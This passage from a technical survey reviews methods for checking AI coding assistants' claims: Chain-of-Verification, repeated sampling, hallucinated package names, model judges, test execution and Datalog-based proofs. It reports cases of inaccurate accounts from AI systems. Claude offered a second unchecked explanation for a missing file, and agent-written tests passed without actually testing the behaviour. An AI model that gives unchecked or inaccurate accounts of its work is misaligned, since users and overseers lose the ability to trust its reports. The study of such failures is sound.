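Extra model calls may improve accuracy more when they generate independent answers than when they critique existing ones. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems. After two rounds of debate, with nine responses per problem, the models got 83.0% of the problems right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

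These models date from 2023 and could not look anything up. An assistant with access to a repository can reopen the file, so it has a better basis for judging its answer a second time.

### Answering check questions without the draft

A model checking its own draft is less likely to repeat a mistake if the draft is not in its prompt. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model writes a draft, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and then revises the draft.

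They tested several versions on Llama 65B, an open model. One task had 56 questions asking for lists, such as politicians born in Boston. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect names per answer.

| Version | Correct names | Incorrect names | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Check with the draft in the prompt | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Check without the draft, one prompt for all questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
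| Check without the draft, one prompt per question | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Leaving out the draft helped. The best version cut incorrect names by 77%, but also cut correct ones by 36%. Nearly two thirds of the remaining names were wrong.

The trade-off was better for short biographies, where the researchers added a step that compared the answer to each verification question with the draft. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By these figures, unsupported facts fell by roughly half, from 7.3 to 3.5, and supported facts fell slightly, from 9.3 to 8.8.

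The method worked because the model could recall facts it had failed to use in its lists. Only about 17% of the listed names were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on a harder set of lists, where they led to 22% correct names instead of 19%. In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. A verifier for the `fetch` answer should therefore ask which errors the function catches, not whether it retries on every network error.

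Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no documents, so both the draft and the check relied on the model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without external data, the method can confirm wrong answers in specialised fields. Private code is an extreme case, because the model has to guess when writing the draft and again when checking it. In the original experiment, a search-based system, PerplexityAI, was still more accurate on very rare facts, which gives some support to this concern.

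Experiments with newer models show modest gains, though on different tasks. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder 480B and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to evaluate a system that writes tests for a program from a description of what it should do. The system also writes several candidate programs, revises them with Chain-of-Verification, and keeps the tests that agree with the best-supported candidate.

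Removing Chain-of-Verification lowered recall, the share of valid tests the system kept, by 2 to 6 percentage points in five of six comparisons and by about 12 in the sixth. Precision, the share of kept tests that were valid, changed by at most one point in five comparisons and fell by three in the other. The method therefore mainly stopped the system from discarding valid tests. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, because the version without it made a single attempt at each program with no further model calls.

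In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, an average of 24.7% of the Python packages that the eight small models named did not exist. A strategy labelled "S-Ref", apparently short for self-refinement, lowered this to 19.0%. But always choosing the most likely token lowered it almost as much, to 19.3%, and retrieval lowered it to 11.5%.

### Inventions that recur

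An assistant can also ask a model the same question several times and trust only the claims that recur, which can remove random errors. Taherkhani and colleagues had models complete each test several times and kept the most common version. This raised the share of valid tests by 3 to 13 percentage points over a single attempt.

Agreement between repeated answers can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often this happens with package names, in an experiment that Churilov later replicated on newer models. They reran 500 requests that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and never for 39%. Checking for agreement would catch the names that never came back, but would count the ones that recurred every time as the best supported.

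A model can be expected to repeat an invented name across answers if that name is the most likely continuation of the text. The same applies when a model infers a function's behaviour from its name, so ten separate answers may all make the same false claim about `fetch`.

Asking about a name directly worked better. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three were right more than 75% of the time. For names from its own output, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision and recall of 0.89. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. A model may therefore reject a name that it keeps generating, much as Llama answered individual questions better than it wrote lists. This check depends on the model having seen the real packages in training, and it will not have seen the classes in a private repository.

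Checking with a different model gives some protection, but less than a count of distinct errors suggests. On average, two of Churilov's five models shared 22% of their combined invented names. All five invented 104 of the 2,282 distinct names (less than 5%), but those 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%, when the counts for each model are added together. The invented names that developers are most likely to see are therefore often ones that all five models produce. Churilov compared names across the whole set of requests, so the models did not necessarily invent a shared name in reply to the same request. The models also did not check one another's answers.

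It is hard to predict which pair of models will make different mistakes. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models with a program that detected invented packages and made the model try again. If the retries failed, a second model from the same family took over, but it fixed only 16.5% of the remaining failures. The paper suggests pairing models from different families, but Churilov's results show that this isn't reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared only 18% of their combined invented names, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, from different companies, shared 34%, the most of any pair.

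### How well do model judges check answers about code?

Repeated verification depends on how well a verifier can judge a single claim. Kovács and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on coding-assistant answers about real repositories. Each checker received a developer's request, code from the repository and an answer, and most had to mark the unsupported passages. The code test had 2,015 answers from 12 repositories that did not appear in the benchmark's training data.

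The researchers counted how many characters the marked passages shared with the passages that were actually faulty. They summarised precision P and recall R as span-F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

| Checker | Trained on | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | Answers about prose | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not trained for this task | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
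| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not trained for this task | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT | This benchmark | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | This benchmark | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The best checker has 2 billion parameters, compared with 550 billion for Nemotron, so training mattered more than size in this test. About 87% of the text that Nemotron marked was correct, compared with 40% for the best checker. The best checker also missed 39% of the faulty text. A loop that deleted every passage it marked would remove a good deal of true material.

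Four other checkers gave a single verdict on each whole answer. One of them, MiniCheck-7B, flagged every faulty answer (recall 1.00), but only about half of the answers it flagged were faulty (precision 0.50). A program that rejected every answer would get the same scores, because 50.3% of the test answers were faulty. MiniCheck-7B therefore showed no ability to tell good answers from bad ones. In the formula for the loop, c and s would both be about 100%.

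The other three seem to have similar problems, judging by their precision and recall. HHEM-2.1-Open rejected 86% of the faulty answers and about 87% of the correct ones. Granite Guardian did slightly better, rejecting 90% of the faulty answers and roughly 80% of the correct ones. Lynx-8B rejected 73% of the faulty answers and roughly 68% of the correct ones.

Kovács and colleagues found two main reasons for the false alarms. The first is that the benchmark's answers are based on software repairs. An answer may give a repaired function, a few changed lines or an instruction to replace one piece of code with another. The new code is not yet in the repository, so the untrained judges often marked it as fabricated. The general instructions made this mistake more likely by defining a hallucinated passage as one that the supplied context did not support. A prompt written for the task raised Nemotron's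 precision only from 0.11 to 0.13.

The judge also sees only part of the repository. Suppose an answer recommends calling `fetch(url, attempts=5)` and the judge has only `jobs/sync.py`, which calls `fetch(url)` and never mentions `attempts`. The real parameter then looks invented. The researchers had added missing definitions to prevent this, but in a small follow-up test, judges still treated gaps in the code they were shown as evidence of fabrication.

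The results may understate how well untrained judges do on ordinary questions. An explanation of existing code describes what the repository already contains, so new lines would cause fewer false alarms. With the general instructions, gpt-oss-120b scored a span-F1 of 0.67 on answers about README files, 0.33 on summaries of tool output and 0.18 on code. Both large judges were also open models, so the test does not show how well the strongest closed models would do.

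The results may overstate how well the trained checkers catch real mistakes. Gemma 4 31B created the test errors by changing small parts of correct answers, for example by swapping a condition or replacing a real method with an invented one, and the checkers had learned from thousands of examples made the same way. Real mistakes may look different. An artificial edit can conflict with the rest of the answer, whereas a model that misunderstands `fetch` may write several sentences that agree with one another.

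Some of the hardest errors for the best checker to catch were wrong fields and conditions built from real names. The false claim about when `fetch` retries is one example.

### Gathering evidence until nothing new turns up

Leith used a process close to a loop that searches the code again, though the aim was to score statements that Claude had already made while building its program. Leith had a model split Claude's 678 replies to the user into individual statements and scored about 3,900 of them:

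1. A script collected evidence by searching the code, running it again and tracing its history.
2. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the statement against this evidence.
3. If it needed more, it searched the code, the project's documents and the records of the sessions, then judged the statement again.
4. The process stopped when a round added no new evidence.

About 60% of the statements needed no further evidence after the first judgement. Another 35% needed one extra round, and 5% needed two. OpenAI's Codex then also scored the statements, and a person checked 400 of the verdicts.

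| Kind of statement | Accurate, according to Claude | Accurate, according to Codex | Agreement between AI and human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 94.3% | 94.4% | 98.2% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| The cause of a problem | 89.3% | 90.5% | 96.6% |
| A proposed change | 79.4% | 79.8% | 93.3% |

The figures for proposed changes are low partly because they count every proposal the user rejected as a failure. Without those proposals, accuracy was 93.4% according to Claude and 92.2% according to Codex.

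Small error rates add up over a whole reply. Excluding the proposals, 23.0% of replies contained at least one inaccurate statement according to Claude, and 21.6% according to Codex.

Leith's scorers agreed closely with a person, which suggests that a model can check claims about code well when it has enough evidence. The untrained judges in the benchmark by Kovács and colleagues did much worse, but they used older models and saw only a fixed excerpt, while Leith's scorers could search the whole project.

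Leith's scorers could also see whether a later fix had solved the problem when they judged a diagnosis, whereas an assistant has to check its answer before any fix has been tried. The 60% refers only to when the search for evidence ended, and a search can end without finding the decisive file. Because the process did not rewrite the replies, it does not show how often corrections introduce new errors.

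Some of Claude's mistakes would have been easy to catch. It wrote that four functions ran "millions of times", although it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and the highest count was 296,681. A verifier could have found this error by comparing the sentence with the counts already in the context. Claude also said that the program recovered certain data through a routine called `readFrom`, when it used `writeTo`. Both routines exist, so a verifier would have had to trace how the program worked to find this error.

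In a third case, Claude replaced one wrong explanation with another. The user could not find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude said the file was in its own sandbox, a separate environment for running commands. It then ran the same command there and got the same error. Claude next said the file had been wiped during a long wait, but the file had never existed because every attempt to create it had failed. The error in the sandbox contradicted the first explanation but did not support the second, which Claude also gave without checking. A verifier therefore has to gather evidence for each correction, as it does for the original claim.

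## Can running or proving code settle claims about behaviour?

A verifier cannot always tell from reading code what it will do when it runs. In the SimpleLogin question described earlier, two contacts can share a reply address because the database has no rule against duplicates. The code takes the first match the database returns, but does not specify which contact that will be. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore required answers to report what happened in live tests.

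Even when a program's text determines its behaviour, working out that behaviour by reading can be hard. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 480 questions about what happens inside 12 Python projects during particular tests. The models could only read the files, and the correct answers came from a tracing program that recorded real runs. GPT-5.4 did best, with 37.7% exactly right. On questions about a single test, it got 64% of those about errors right and 7% of those about how values pass between variables. Many questions asked for complete lists of executed lines, which developers rarely need. But few of GPT-5.4's failures were due to strict marking, since 93% of its wrong answers were substantially wrong.

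### A five-line test of `fetch`

This program tests whether `fetch` retries a refused connection:

```
1  from unittest.mock import patch
2  from net.fetch import fetch
3  with patch("http.client.HTTPConnection.request", side_effect=ConnectionRefusedError) as request:
4      try: fetch("http://example.com/")
5      except ConnectionRefusedError: print(request.call_count)
```

Line 3 replaces the function that contacts the server with a stand-in that always raises `ConnectionRefusedError`. The program prints 1, the number of times `fetch` tried. If `fetch` retried on every network error, the program would print 3. This run is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim about every network error.

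The run does not prove that `fetch` never retries a refused connection. It used one address, the default number of attempts and one version of Python, and it skipped the real network code. A server's name can have several addresses, and Python's library tries them in turn within a single call to `request`, so a real run could contact the server more than once. The test also does not check timing. The 10-second limit on line 8 of `net/fetch.py` applies to each wait for data, so a server that sent a few bytes every nine seconds would never trigger it. Nor did the test run the sync job, which may use other settings.

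Reading the code fills some of these gaps. The condition on line 11 is the same for every address and every value of `attempts`, so a reader can extend the result to untested inputs. Running the test confirms that the reader has understood how Python's error types relate.

*Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024) automates this kind of test. A model writes tests from a code comment, and the results of running them indicate how likely the comment is to be accurate. The paper reports a robust statistical relationship between test results and comment accuracy. A single failed test is weaker evidence, because the model may have misread the comment when it wrote the test.

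### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A weaker test might check only that `fetch` raises `ConnectionRefusedError`. It would pass, but it would also pass if `fetch` retried on every network error, because that version raises the same error after its third attempt.

An agent could also call `fetch` in a sandbox with no network access. Python would then fail to look up the server's name and raise `socket.gaierror`, which line 11 does not catch. The agent would see `fetch` fail immediately and conclude that it does not retry refused connections. That conclusion would be correct, but the run would not have tested it, because no server refused a connection.

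Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar fault in a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for paperless-ngx, a document manager. The test covered an email-processing function but used only messages that the function had already seen. It still passed after the researchers replaced the function's body with `return 0`. Deliberately breaking the code shows whether a test can detect a difference. For `fetch`, an agent could change line 11 to `except OSError:` in a temporary copy. The five-line test would then print 3 instead of 1, while the weaker test would still pass.

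Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, met this problem on a larger scale. Bolo is a collection of machine-learning models with programs that run them, and agents write or repair these programs. Some of the programs ran without errors but ignored their input and merely printed a few lines. The researchers therefore built HalluVer, which traces how data moves through a program without running it. It checks three things:

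1. The program loads the intended model.
2. It runs that model on the input.
3. The result of that computation reaches the output.

A human expert reviewed every program that HalluVer flagged and an equal number that it did not.

| | Repaired programs | Programs written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without errors | 481 | 1,316 |
| Flagged by HalluVer | 91 | 119 |
| Flagged correctly | 67 | 71 |
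| Flagged wrongly | 24 | 48 |
| Faulty programs in the unflagged sample | 1 of 91 | 0 of 119 |

At least 14% of the repaired programs that ran were therefore faulty, as were at least 5% of those written from scratch. Li and colleagues report a recall of 98.5% for the repaired programs, but the only missed faulty program they count is the one found in the sample of unflagged programs. If the unflagged programs outside the sample were faulty at the same rate, recall would be about 94%. Half of the wrong flags were on programs that used software HalluVer did not yet cover.

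A verifier can check the evidence for an answer in the same way, by confirming that a test calls the function in question and that the printed result depends on that call. This would expose a test that prints a fixed "1", but not the weaker test of `fetch`, because its result does come from `fetch`. Data-flow analysis also does not show that the output is correct.

### Turning an explanation into formal statements

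A proof can cover every input, which a test usually can't. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, used formal logic to check an agent's explanation, instead of proving the answer from the code. An explanation is correct if two implications hold:

meaning of the code ⇒ agent's claims

agent's claims ⇒ verification condition

The researchers checked only whether the claims, if true, establish the conclusion. They left checking whether the claims are true of the code to future work.

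Their first experiment used 20 bugs in which a program read a variable before giving it a value. A debugging tool had already detected each bug in a running program, so the agent knew the bug was real and only had to explain it. The method works as follows:

1. The agent, which runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, searches the code and explains the bug in prose.
2. A model collects any missing code and lists the lines through which the bad value passes.
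3. A model translates this list into facts in Datalog, a logic language. In one example, the facts state that `data_` has no value at line 375 of `audio_buffer.cc`, that it flows to `buffer` at line 2538 of `stream_encoder.c`, and that the program uses `buffer` there.
4. Soufflé, a program that evaluates Datalog, checks whether the facts form a complete chain. Leaving out the locations, the condition is: uninitialized(x) ∧ flow(x, y) ∧ use(y).

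If the chain is complete, the verifier answers "yes". Otherwise it answers "don't know".

The agent explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. With one translation each, the verifier confirmed 18 of the 88. When the researchers translated each explanation five times and combined the facts, it confirmed 36, with at least one for 13 of the bugs. Using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the number confirmed with a single translation from 18 to 27.

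A "don't know" from the verifier is only weak evidence that an explanation is invalid. With five translations, the verifier returned "don't know" for 52 valid explanations and all 12 invalid ones, so 81% (52/64) of the explanations it failed to confirm were valid, compared with 88% of all explanations before the check. It usually failed to confirm an explanation because the model's translation left out a fact that the prose contained.

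A "yes" is much stronger evidence, because the verifier confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations it was tested on. But that sample is small, so the true rate of false confirmation could be as high as about 22%.

### Do two pieces of code do the same thing?

The second experiment tested whether two versions of a program are equivalent, meaning that they leave matching variables with the same values. No method can decide this for every pair of programs, so the verifier uses a conservative rule that treats two function calls as equal only if the functions have the same name and equal inputs.

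This caution exposed an error about two C++ functions, `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()`. The agent assumed from their names that they were opposites, but `has_value()` checks whether a message is present and `IsEmpty()` checks whether its size is zero, so both return true for a message that is present but blank. The agent repeated its mistake even when the researchers gave it both definitions. The verifier rejected the answer because the names differed.

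The table shows all 20 pairs.

| Agent's answer | Truth | Verifier's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Different | Different | Different | 6 |
| Equivalent | Different | Different | 6 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Different | 3 |
| Different | Equivalent | Different | 2 |

The verifier caught six of the agent's eight errors but also rejected three correct answers. In the two it missed, the agent had not retrieved all the relevant code, so the facts were incomplete.

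The figure of six out of eight is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "different" would have caught the same six errors. The verifier gave that answer for 17 of the 20 pairs. It was more useful in recognising three equivalent pairs without wrongly accepting any others. The researchers had also chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because the method could represent them fully.

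### When the translation is wrong

If the translation leaves out a fact, the verifier may fail to confirm a correct explanation. A false fact is more dangerous because it can make a wrong explanation pass. Suppose an assistant claims that `fetch` retries refused connections, and a model translates its explanation into one rule and two facts:

```
retries(F, E) :- loops(F), catches(F, E).
loops("fetch").
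catches("fetch", "ConnectionRefusedError").
```

The first line means that a function retries after an error if it has a loop and catches that error. The conclusion follows from the two facts, so the verifier would approve it. But the last fact is false, and the check does not compare it with line 11.

Sistla and colleagues consider it safe in practice to combine several translations, because each pass only adds missing facts and the formal check should catch any inconsistencies. For the uninitialised variables, however, the condition depends only on whether a chain exists, so each extra pass could add a false fact that completes one.

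The remedy is to have a program extract the facts from the code. A parser that read line 11 would produce `catches("fetch", "TimeoutError")`, and the proof about refused connections would fail. Sistla and colleagues suggest using CodeQL, a tool for querying code. Formalising everything is harder, and Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, consider it impractical for arbitrary repositories because someone would have to define the exact meaning of every language and framework involved.

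### Do agents answer better when they can run code?

Ugare and Chandra tested how much careful reading helps agents that can search a repository but not run its code. Before answering, an agent had to fill in a template with the location and confirmed behaviour of every function it had examined, the path of important values through the code, and evidence against an alternative answer. On the 15 questions of RubberDuckBench, using the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 84.2% to 84.8%.

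The template does not guarantee a complete search. In one case, the agent traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it described, and it confidently gave a wrong answer. Two models scored the answers, which is a weakness because RubberDuckBench had found a model judge unreliable on these same questions.

The closest controlled comparison of agents with and without code execution uses repair tasks. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 such tasks from SWE-bench. In one condition, they told the agents not to run tests or project scripts and did not install the project's dependencies.

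| Agent and task set | Solved without running code | Solved with running allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference was 1.25 percentage points, and none of the four differences was statistically significant. Each set had only 100 tasks, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Without execution, Claude Code used 56–62% fewer tokens and took about half as long.

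Poorly chosen tests help explain the result. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed in both conditions. Where the agent had tested its repair, its own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and 100% for Codex, yet the repairs failed the official tests.

These results may not carry over to questions about behaviour. An agent can write a correct repair without running the code, but it has to run the code to report an observed value. On SWE Atlas, the models that answered best generally ran more code, although stronger models may do more of everything. *FactReview* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it checks claims in research papers. On 28 papers with code, removing execution raised the system's rate of wrongly marking claims as supported from 6.5% to 8.0%. None of these experiments gave the same agent the same questions about a repository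 with and without permission to run it.

### What running code costs and what it cannot answer

Before an agent can run a project, it has to set up an environment with the right language version and libraries. For RepoEviQA, Hu and Xing had an agent build these environments and graded each one "full" if the project's own tests ran, "partial" if the project could only be built or imported, and "failed" otherwise. A separate program then repeated the tests and confirmed that the setup had not changed any of the project's files. Even in prepared environments, 15–34% of the test runs that Claude Code and Codex made after editing code failed because of the environment.

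Running unfamiliar code can also have side effects. A call to `sync` in the example repository would contact a real server, and would take at least two and a half minutes if the server refused every connection. Code in other projects might send email or delete records. A sandbox limits the damage, but it can change the behaviour under test, as the failed name lookup did.

Concurrent code may behave differently each time it runs. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 100 independent runs, and about 300 runs reduce that chance to 5%. This may be one reason for the low scores on concurrency in RepoEviQA.

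An agent cannot answer some questions by running code or proving properties of it. A developer may ask why `fetch` catches only timeouts. Whoever narrowed line 11 may have deliberately left refused connections for the sync job to handle, or may have forgotten about them, and the program runs the same way either way. The reason might be in the commit message or in a discussion among the developers. If the assistant doesn't find it, it can describe what line 11 does and say that it found no stated reason.
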